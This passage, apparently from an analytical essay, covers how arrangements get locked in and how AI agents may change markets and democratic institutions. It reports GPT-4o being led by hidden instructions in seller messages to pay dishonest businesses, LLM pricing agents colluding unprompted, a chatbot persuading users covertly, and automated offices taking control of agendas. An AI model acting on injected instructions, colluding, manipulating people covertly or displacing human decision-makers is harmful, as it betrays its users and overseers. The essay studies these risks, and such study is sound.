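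Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence in the typing experiments that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. Puffert agrees that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10 per cent. Either way, Puffert accepts that switching would cost more than it gained. The keyboard is fairly good evidence that history affects which standard people use, but it gives little support to the claim that lock-in does great harm.

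David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, accuses such critics of circular reasoning. They infer that QWERTY must be close to the best choice if a company with thousands of typists keeps it. But the most profitable choice for one company, given what everyone else already uses, may differ from what would have been best for all companies. David also asks why the burden of proof falls only on those who suspect a large loss, and not on those who assume a small one.

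This exchange matters less for laws and customs than for technologies such as keyboards. Pierson notes that nobody can patent a better constitution or sell shares in it, so the profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is much weaker in politics. They also take for granted the property rights and capital markets that make investment in better alternatives possible, and these are themselves institutions. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) maintain that there is no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but concede that less is known about other settings, which is a reason to be cautious about both sides' claims when applying them to courts or legislatures.

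### How people have changed entrenched arrangements

British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from the small wagons, which an earlier researcher had defended as suited to small deliveries.

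The mines and other private owners could legally make the railways either carry their old wagons or pay them substantial compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons were gone. Replacing the wagons was therefore unprofitable for the railways, even though it would have benefited the country. After the Second World War, Britain nationalised both the mines and the railways, and a remedy soon followed.

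Liebowitz and Margolis might answer that the small wagons were efficient until then because replacing them cost too much. But much of that cost came from the property rules, which people could change. Similarly, if a company says that bringing people back into an automated institution is too expensive, the expense may result from a contract or licence that the company itself asked for.

Railways in North America managed a similar change without nationalisation. They widely used six track gauges in the 1870s, but agreed on one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic became valuable. Companies that had merged into larger systems could convert their own lines, and independent companies cooperated because they all gained from through traffic. In Spain, by contrast, an estimated cost of 5 billion dollars has prevented conversion to the gauge used in France. Wherever railways did settle on a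 common gauge, they chose one of the earliest, so they made their tracks compatible without reconsidering which gauge was best.

Governments can also coordinate a change by setting a date for everyone. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of metric units, which would have been difficult if people had decided separately. However, he considers this an easy case, because switching was a small burden for each person once others did the same. He doubts governments will often be willing or able to force a change that is burdensome in itself.

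Sometimes an arrangement has to fail before people abandon it. Farmers may be unable to control pests with predatory insects while their neighbours spray chemicals, because drifting spray kills the insects. All the farms in an area may have to change together. Puffert reports that new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken such local lock-ins. David thinks disruptions are more frequent than the examples of keyboards and track gauges suggest. AI systems that enforced rules reliably might make such disruptions rarer.

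AI agents could make some of these changes much easier. Spain would have to move its rails, but software could convert a million coded contracts to plain ones overnight, and an agent could help hundreds of lenders agree on a date. Other difficulties would remain. A lender whose staff had never judged a loan would need years to train them, and whoever profited from the coded contracts could still refuse to cooperate. Britain overcame that kind of obstacle only when the state had authority over both the mines and the railways.

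### When everyone stops checking

Lock-in can also begin with individual work habits. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) describes five ways people can use AI: treat its output as a prompt for their own reasoning, develop ideas jointly with it, check its work before using it, adjust how carefully they check it to the stakes, or delegate, accepting its output with little scrutiny. Hila argues that delegation can spread even if everyone would prefer a world in which people checked.

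The reason is a prisoner's dilemma like the shopkeepers' in an earlier section. Someone who skips the checks saves time at once, while the harm from undetected errors falls largely on others. As more people delegate, careful workers find it harder to keep up and start delegating too. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in, and modifies Arthur's payoff rule to describe it:

U = P(n)/C + rn.

Here U is what a person gains from delegating, n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, and r is the gain from each other person who works the same way. In Arthur's model, adoption only makes a standard more attractive. Hila assumes that beyond some point, adoption also lowers quality, because errors accumulate and people lose the ability to notice them.

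Suppose 100 analysts write reports that draw on one another's work. A checked report has a quality of 100 and takes 10 units of effort. A delegated report takes only 5, but its quality falls from 100 by 0.6 for each analyst who delegates. Each analyst's benefit is quality divided by effort, plus r for every analyst who works the same way, where r is 0.08. If everyone checks, each analyst gets 100/10 + 8, or 18. The first to delegate gets about 20, so others follow. Once everyone delegates, quality is down to 40 and each analyst gets 40/5 + 8, or 16. Everyone is worse off than when they all checked, but an analyst who went back to checking while the others delegated would get only about 10.

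Hila does not test the model on data, and the result depends heavily on how far quality falls. If delegated reports in this example never fell below a quality of 50, the analysts would be at least as well off delegating, because it would take half the effort. Better AI could therefore remove the dilemma, at least for the analysts. It could also make the remaining errors harder to spot, and some of the resulting harm would fall on readers who relied on the reports.

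Delegation lock-in may not last even without better AI. Hila expects it to become unstable if undetected errors spread and customers can no longer tell good work from bad. A minority that keeps insisting on understanding or checking results could also stop delegation from taking over completely. If neither happens, organisations could require people to disclose their use of AI and record where their claims came from, then audit the results.

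Such rules are easier to introduce early. In the example, a penalty of 2 for skipping the checks would keep all the analysts checking if it applied from the start. Once everyone had delegated, getting the first analyst to check again would take a penalty of about 6, and more if she had forgotten how.

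## Markets in which AI agents do much of the trading

People rebuilt stock exchanges to suit trading software within about twenty years, so securities trading is the best precedent for how AI agents might change other markets and how far people can reform such markets afterwards.

### How software took over stock trading

In the early 2000s, brokers and specialists on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled most trading in its listed shares. Electronic rivals were faster, but the rules generally stopped them from ignoring a better price on the floor, even if a person took many seconds to confirm it. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted rules that protected only prices a computer could trade on immediately.

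By the SEC's figures, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79 per cent in January 2005 to 25 per cent in October 2009, and its average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. In 2010 the SEC noted that most estimates attributed at least half of all share volume to high-frequency traders, whose programs place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. Most of Chicago's futures pits closed in 2015. The New York Stock Exchange kept its trading floor, but when it closed the floor for two months during the 2020 pandemic, trading continued electronically.

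Small investors lost little when software replaced floor trading, because they had never traded on the floor themselves and their brokers' software now traded for them more cheaply. But people trading by hand can no longer expect to act on public news before the price moves.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full account.

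Within five weeks of the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Later that year it required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange. From 2013, exchanges blocked trades too far from a share's recent average price. This rule caused more than 1,200 pauses on one day in August 2015, and the exchanges had to revise it. In 2016 the SEC approved an exchange that delays every order by 350 millionths of a second, so that the fastest traders gain less from their speed.

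A market dominated by machines can therefore be reformed, but none of these reforms gave the work back to human traders. Reform was easier than it might be elsewhere, because one regulator had authority over all the exchanges and the damage was obvious within minutes. Even so, brokers did not begin reporting to a single record of all share orders until 2020, eight years after the SEC required one.

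### Rebuilding a shop for agents

Online shops have only begun to adapt to AI agents. Suppose a shop that sells bicycle parts publishes its prices, stock and delivery times in a fixed format for agents. It also cuts its advertising, because bots are less susceptible to advertisements made for people, as Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports. A shopper without an agent loses little while the shop keeps its ordinary pages, but if the shop drops those pages, she can no longer see what it sells. To restore them, the shop would need new photographs and descriptions, and staff to answer questions.

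Shops also need to know which agents to trust. Forter advises them to recognise agents that use Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol or a standard called Web Bot Auth, both of which let an agent prove its identity with every request. OpenAI's Wallet lets an agent pay by card within limits that its user sets, and a protocol called x402 lets a program pay a few cents in digital currency for a single piece of data. Nobody could approve thousands of such payments by hand. Shops might also start treating visitors without a digital signature as suspicious and make people pass extra checks. A shop that still took cards could easily return to the old system, but a publisher that had replaced subscriptions with tiny charges would have to win its subscribers back.

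Fast-changing prices are harder to give up. If shops change their prices every minute, a person who spends ten minutes comparing them may find that the best offer is gone. One shop could promise to hold its prices for an hour, but agents would exploit the promise. Suppose it charges 100 euros for a wheel. If the wholesale price rises and its rivals start charging 104, agents will buy up its stock at 100. If its rivals cut their price to 96, agents will buy from them instead. The shop loses either way, so slowing price changes would probably require a rule that binds all shops, like those stock exchanges adopted.

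Contracts written for software can also remove discretion. If a supplier's program collects a penalty for late payment, a shopkeeper can't ask for another week because of a funeral unless someone has written that exception into the code. She may also be unable to check whether she owed the penalty. Software could translate the terms into ordinary language, but both sides would again need people who knew how to settle a dispute.

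### Agent commerce in late 2026

AI agents made only a small share of purchases during the 2026 holiday sales, though they ordered from many retailers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, cites the payments company Adyen, which put agents at less than 0.5 per cent of the transactions it processed from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. The fraud-prevention firm Accertify found that agents placed orders at 55 per cent of the retailers in its Black Friday sample but made well under 1 per cent of purchases. On Forter's network, agents' orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

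Larger figures usually measure something broader than purchases by AI agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91 per cent in a year, but that traffic includes people who click a chatbot's link and then buy for themselves. Even including those people, AI assistants accounted for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that Wahba cites.

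Some purchases by AI agents may go uncounted. In a survey of merchants, PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90 per cent saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently track AI-driven visits to a completed purchase.

Forecasts are far higher than these measurements, and many come from firms that benefit from the trend:

- Before the sales, the software company Salesforce projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of the $357 billion it expected shoppers to spend worldwide in Cyber Week, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). That is about 21 per cent, but "drive" is a much looser standard than an agent placing the order.
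- Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing business, expects agents to make about 10 per cent of purchases around Cyber Monday in 2027.
- The trade group ICSC and the consulting firm McKinsey project that agents could account for $1 trillion in US consumer retail by 2030, as International Business Times' *Agentic Commerce Has Arrived, But Not Without Complications* (2026) reports.

Oteh's forecast requires agents' share to grow more than tenfold in a year. That is conceivable, because agents' orders on Forter's network grew sixteenfold in the three months to late November. But Meta launched its Muse agent during those months, and such a launch may not happen every year. Shoppers are also reluctant to let agents shop entirely on their own. In Accenture's survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, only 9 per cent were open to fully autonomous shopping, although 74 per cent said they would trust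 a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them.

Caution about using AI agents to shop may be justified. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent each of 22 agents on 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The agents bought or suggested a suitable product on only 57 per cent of the trips. The other trips often failed because the agent hadn't asked the right questions.

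Payments by software are numerous but small. *A402* (2026) reports that x402 processed more than 100 million payments in its first seven months, worth $24 million, or about 24 cents each. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that 11.64 million payments on one blockchain totalled $639,049, or about 5 cents each.

Even these counts may exaggerate adoption. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intermediary covers the transaction fees and that the blockchain does not show who controls a payment. Someone who wanted the protocol to look popular could therefore pay themselves thousands of times at almost no cost. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that x402 payments look identical to other transfers of the same type, so it treats its own count as an upper bound.

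Investors are nevertheless paying for infrastructure. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) reports that four companies raised $515 million in 2026 for internet services designed for agents. That is about 26 times the value of the agents' orders that Stripe recorded over the holiday weekend. One of the companies, Exa, handles 2 billion requests a month. Such investment is hard to recover and could help lock in agents' rules, but if shoppers stay away, the investors will lose their money.

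### What happens when agents trade with each other

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which language models acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses such as restaurants, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The top models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only under ideal search conditions.

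All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering fast gave businesses 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better deal. A restaurant owner who answered by hand would have had little chance, however good her food was. A flaw in the agents could therefore exclude people from a market, even if no customer had asked for speed.

The researchers also let businesses try to manipulate the agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest businesses when messages contained hidden instructions. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate.

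A more capable agent doesn't always get its user a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over the supply of a product that retailed for 60, which left a margin of 30 to divide. Across 240 negotiations per model at each retail price, more capable models tended to reach balanced deals instead of winning more for the buyer. When the retail price rose to 120, GPT-5.2 kept the buyer's share fairly stable, while two weaker models reached deals more favourable to buyers. This makes it less likely that people with the best agents will get better deals than everyone else, but a buyer who pays for a better agent may also get a worse deal without knowing it.

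AI agents may also be too slow to leave markets in which they do badly, and dishonest sellers have little reason to change if their customers keep coming back. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used AI agents to recreate an experiment first run with human subjects, in which sellers know better than customers what the customers need, as car mechanics often do. Under some instructions, AI customers kept approaching sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out of the market, and some AI sellers kept trading at a loss.

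*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) studies how buyers can end up worse off even when their AI agents choose well. It simulates two sellers that can split the same total price into different combinations of fees, and measures both how often an AI buyer chooses correctly and how buyers and sellers are affected. Suppose an agent picks the cheaper of two offers 95 per cent of the time. If both sellers add a 5-euro fee, the agent may remain just as accurate, but its user pays 5 euros more.

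Markets for AI agents may work nearly as well with rules that anyone can understand as with rules that only software can follow. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Because agents try to pay less than a job is worth to them, the job can go to an agent that values it less than another does. If one agent values a job at 10 and bids 6, while another values it at 8 and bids 7, the second wins and 2 units of value are lost. In theory, such auctions may achieve only about 63 per cent of the possible value. In the paper's simulations, the losses were often much smaller because competition kept the winning bids high.

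### When agents set the prices

Cooperation among sellers harms customers if it keeps prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who had language models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The models settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Earlier researchers found the same with simpler learning programs. This is a problem for competition law, which mostly targets agreements between firms.

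Monitoring that helps neighbours trust each other can also help sellers overcharge them, because the condition that kept the shopkeepers' agreement going also applies to prices. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. If both keep the price high, each earns 30 euros a week. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 50 a week until the rival notices, and after that they both earn 10. High prices last if each shop's weight on the future, δ, is at least (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), or 0.5. If the rival takes two weeks to notice, δ must be at least 0.71. Two shops whose δ is 0.55 would therefore compete if their owners compared prices every fortnight, but could keep prices high if their agents compared them weekly.

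Shoppers' agents could end this arrangement. If they searched thoroughly enough that undercutting earned 60 instead of 50, the threshold would rise to 0.6 and high prices would not last.

Differences between sellers also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models agents that differ in patience and predicts that impatient agents will have a stronger incentive to cut prices. In the kettle example, a shop with a δ of 0.9 can't keep prices high alongside one with a δ of 0.4. This protection would weaken if most shops bought the same pricing agent.

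Evidence from real markets is scarcer, but a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues suggests that the problem also occurs there. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

### Companies that AI agents would run

Agents today mostly trade with money that belongs to people or companies. Arbel and colleagues propose corporations, owned by humans and run by AI, that would hold property and make contracts in their own names.

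Each corporation would have a secure digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could delegate limited powers to other agents and record each delegation in a public registry. For example, an agent might have authority to spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. Anyone dealing with the agent could check its authority immediately, and a purchase above the limit would fail.

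Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to register before they take significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. Voluntary registration would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, because she never chose to deal with it, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. People buying for themselves would face no new checks. The legal change may be smaller than it sounds, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by algorithms.

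Formally, the agents would only manage property for human owners, who could take all the profits. But the paper suggests that owners might pay successful agents a kind of salary by letting them use some of the corporation's assets for their own goals. Those agents would then control wealth for purposes no person had chosen, even without the broader rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs.

One objection to Arbel and colleagues' scheme is that it would speed up the gradual loss of human power. They reply that it should be compared with the alternative, in which the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies. Under the scheme, governments could tax algorithmic corporations and distribute the money. These taxes might harm the economy less than taxes on people do, because AIs may not work less when taxed. People would also keep the vote, and could use it to ban AIs from critical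 sectors or limit the size of corporations without a good record.

This is a good reply to anyone who would leave things as they are, but governments could also register agents without letting them run corporations. Registration alone would give regulators much of the ability they lacked in May 2010 to find out quickly who had done what. The reply also depends on voters keeping control of governments that might come to rely on taxes from AI-run corporations.

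### Labour's share of income

If agents replaced workers on a large scale, less of a country's income would probably reach people as pay. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 with a share below half.

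The figure shows that employees receive a historically small share of income, but it does not show why. AI shopping agents can hardly be the reason, because they buy so little. The share can also fall without anyone losing pay. Suppose employees receive 500 of an economy's income of 1,000. Companies then install chips that lose 20 in value each year through wear, and customers pay just enough to cover this loss. Gross income includes wear on equipment, so it rises to 1,020. Employees' share falls from 50 to 49 per cent, although their pay is the same and the chips' owners have made no profit.

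The measure also leaves out what people earn from their own businesses and what workers receive as shareholders through their pensions. If it fell more in the industries where agents had taken over the most work, that would be better evidence that AI was responsible.

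## Political institutions that depend less on citizens

Workers whose share of national income falls may also lose influence over their government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, like other institutions, serve people partly because they need them. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, keep the economy running, staff public offices and fight wars. If AI took over these roles, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to respect the results.

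### What governments need from people

Taxes on wages give a government a financial reason to keep people healthy and skilled. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for a training course that costs 1,000 euros per person and raises each person's lifetime tax payments by 2,500 euros. If AI later does most of the work the course prepares people for, so that the course adds only 400 euros in taxes, the government will fund it only if it cares about citizens or needs their votes.

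People can also put pressure on a government by refusing to work. A railway strike can halt a country's freight within a day, but there would be no workers to strike if AI ran the railways. Mohseni's result, that people can gain less by bargaining as AI depends on them less, also applies to citizens and governments if AI does the work that citizens could once refuse to do.

Officials limit what rulers can do because they can delay, leak or refuse an unlawful order. If an order to falsify an election must pass through 20 officials, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 per cent. If software that never refuses replaces 18 of them, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organisation, warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders direct the state as they wish.

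The danger in this example comes from the software's obedience, which developers could change. If they built it to reject unlawful orders, a ruler could not use threats or promotions to make it comply. But anyone able to retrain it could remove that safeguard from every office at once, whereas a ruler would have to replace human officials one by one.

Soldiers can refuse orders too, and some regimes have fallen because troops would not fire on crowds. Governments that relied on mass armies also had reason to keep ordinary people on their side. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to remove much of this protection. The protection may last longer than the others, because soldiers on a street are harder to automate than clerks.

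### How economic and political changes reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens' losses of economic and political influence reinforce each other. Companies can spend some of their profits from automation on campaigns and lobbying, and so win rules that allow more automation. A government that collects more of its revenue from AI also has less reason to protect wages.

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 80 units of tax from wages and 20 from AI companies. A proposed limit on automation would increase revenue from wages by an eighth and reduce revenue from AI companies by a quarter. The government would gain 10 units and lose 5, so it has a financial reason to support the limit. Ten years later, wages bring in 30 units and AI companies 70. The government would now gain less than 4 units from the same limit and lose 17.5. It has become dependent on the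 industry it might need to restrain, without any bribery or deception.

People can usually ask the government to regulate companies they object to, and can oppose the government itself by withholding their labour or funding its opponents. The same process can weaken both remedies, because the government may come to rely on the companies, and people may have less labour to withhold and less money to give. But the government in the example considers only revenue. A government that also had to win elections might still adopt the limit if most voters depended on wages.

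### Whether democracy could be temporary

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argues that democracy may be a product of unusual economic conditions. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Social trends lasting about two centuries have often reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece.

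Garfinkel draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when voters pose little threat to them and refusing people the vote is dangerous. Industrialisation helped meet both conditions. Voters could easily divide a landowner's estate, but dividing a car factory would ruin it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from public schools, which gave them better workers. Refusing democracy became riskier because city crowds could organise more easily than scattered farmers, and governments needed ordinary men for their armies.

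Automation could undo these changes. If people lived on welfare payments while a few owners collected the income from machines, voters might demand far more redistribution, and the owners would gain nothing from spending on schools. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would lose their force, and machines might suppress protests. Garfinkel thinks, without much confidence, that democracy probably won't survive in the long term.

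The long history of dictatorship supports Garfinkel's argument less than it seems to. If industrial conditions explain why democracy spread, we can learn little from ancient kingdoms about countries that are still industrial. Some trends have also lasted far longer than two centuries, as he notes of Christianity and Islam. His argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about what happens if human labour loses nearly all its value than as a forecast for the next few elections.

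Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about rich countries. In his account, democracy lasts if the losers of an election expect to do better by accepting the result than by supporting a dictatorship. Inequality makes defeat harder to accept because the rich have more to lose from redistribution, but growth helps because a tax of one tenth hurts less on a very large income than on a modest one.

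Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with annual incomes below $2,500 per person, and none happened where incomes were above $10,000.

Elections can also repair some of the damage from economic change, a process that Boix calls re-equilibration. If automation put a third of workers out of a job, parties would have to compete for their votes, perhaps by offering retraining or income support, or by restricting the technology. If the policies worked, fewer people would have reason to turn against democracy. A dictator whose allies were benefiting from AI would not face the same pressure to help these workers.

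Boix attaches two conditions, that the shock not be too sudden or too large and that politicians still answer to the public. He worries about the second because the richest 0.01 per cent of American households, who provided 10 to 15 per cent of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, provided 40 per cent in 2012. He also expects AI companies that employ few people to resist paying for broad public programmes. He is much more pessimistic about poorer countries, where automation could take away factory jobs before governments could afford to compensate the people who lose them.

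His reassurance about rich countries may not apply under full automation. Most of them became rich by employing their citizens, so it is unclear from their record whether democracy survived because people had high incomes or because the economy needed their labor. Countries that became rich from oil help separate these explanations.

### What oil states show

A government with oil can raise large sums without taxing its people much or employing many of them. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some evidence for three explanations: oil governments could buy support with low taxes and generous spending, they could afford stronger security forces, and oil wealth did less than industry to create an educated, specialised workforce.

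Such comparisons can mislead, because a country may have both oil and a dictatorship without one causing the other. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared each country with its own past over long periods, in some cases starting before it produced any oil. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic, and in some of their tests resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

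Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis in 2014 and found that oil had begun to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, natural resource wealth does harm mainly when the ruler collects the money. AI profits now go largely to private companies. A government that owned those companies, or depended on taxes from them, would be more like an oil state than one that left the profits in private hands, though private profits raise Boix's worry about money in politics again.

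Thad Dunning argues that oil can make democracy more acceptable to the rich in very unequal countries, such as Venezuela in the decades after 1958, because oil revenue lets the government spend on the poor without heavily taxing the wealthy. The wealthy then have less reason to back a coup. AI revenue might have the same effect if it went to the public, although the AI's owners would still be paying.

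Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which fits Boix's view that established democracies survive in rich countries. The order of events may have mattered, since Norwegians could vote from the start on how to use the oil money. Qatar and Kuwait have high incomes but never became full democracies, which fits Garfinkel's view that wealth alone is not enough.

The evidence gives some support to Garfinkel's account of why dictatorships last, but little to his account of why established democracies would fall. It is an incomplete test of what AI might do, because no country has yet been able to do without its people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers all at once. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but oil-rich rulers have still needed officials to process benefit claims and soldiers to guard their palaces. In oil-rich Norway, most people still work and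 pay tax.

### Measuring who can still decide

People could lose power even while elections continued on schedule, so counting elections would not reveal the loss. Moon and Boudreaux propose a measure based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Their model tracks the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

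In a hypothetical village, five voters decide by majority. Any three can pass a proposal, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The village could lose voters (human disenfranchisement in the model), give votes to automated offices such as budget and planning systems (AI enfranchisement), or do both.

| Who has a vote | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Of people only | Of automated offices only |
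|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 people and 2 offices | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 people and 4 offices | 4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

When two offices join the five voters, three people who agree can no longer be sure of winning, because the other two could side with the offices. Four people who agree still can. With three people and four offices, the people need an office's vote to pass anything, even when they all agree, while the offices can pass whatever they agree on. The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same in both cases, so the village would notice the change only if it looked at who was in them.

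The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. The village would reach it if the budget system's approval were both necessary and sufficient for a proposal to pass. But requiring all five voters to agree also produces a single minimal coalition, made up of the whole village. The end state therefore indicates a loss of human control only if the coalition leaves people out.

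AI can also gain power without a vote by choosing what people vote on. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people may never learn which options the AI left out. An office might even get its way without hiding anything. Suppose the five villagers are choosing between a clinic, a library and a road:

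- Two rank the clinic first, then the library, then the road.
- Two rank the library first, then the road, then the clinic.
- One ranks the road first, then the clinic, then the library.

The clinic beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats the road by four to one, and the road beats the clinic by three to two. An automated office that schedules the votes can therefore choose the winner. To get the clinic, it first puts the library against the road, then puts the library, which wins, against the clinic. To get the road, it first puts the clinic against the library, then puts the clinic, which wins, against the road. The office can do this even though the villagers cast every vote, count the votes correctly, and keep all ten of their minimal coalitions.

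This trick works only when majority preferences form a cycle and people vote for whichever option they prefer in each round. If a majority preferred the clinic to each alternative, the clinic would win regardless of the order of the votes, and the office could defeat it only by keeping it off the ballot. Villagers could guard against that by letting anyone add an option.

For real institutions, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If officials go from rejecting 10 per cent of an AI's recommendations to rejecting 2 per cent, the AI may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking them. An auditor could find out which by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

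### Persuading voters

Counting coalitions would also miss any influence AI had on what voters wanted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

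The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, while AI moved it by about 12.9 points.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much opinions changed, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

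AI also increased charitable giving in an experiment where participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

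Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent the first four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

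Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true shift could be zero.

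These findings are more consistent than they first appear. The open conversation moved answers by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 per cent of the scale's length, which is close to the 12.9 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for AI. The studies covered different issues in different countries, but both found a large immediate effect when someone had a persuasive conversation. The findings differ because hidden persuasion rarely leads to such conversations.

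Part of the gap arises because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the hidden group never saw a mention. This was despite Velez and colleagues adding an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for people who never saw an argument for the chatbot's assigned side doubles the effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

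The remaining gap probably reflects weaker arguments and the passage of time. A hidden mention of basic income was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and came while the user was trying to do something else. Many users had also seen it weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to mention it in the last 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, but this comparison is only suggestive because the group was not random. Repetition did not seem to help, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but changed their minds no more than others.

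A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and people might notice. Even with the restrained instructions, users in the hidden group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Small effects can also decide close votes. If half of a country's voters used a chatbot that moved their support by 1 point, the national result would shift by half a point, enough to reverse a referendum that would otherwise end 50.2 to 49.8.

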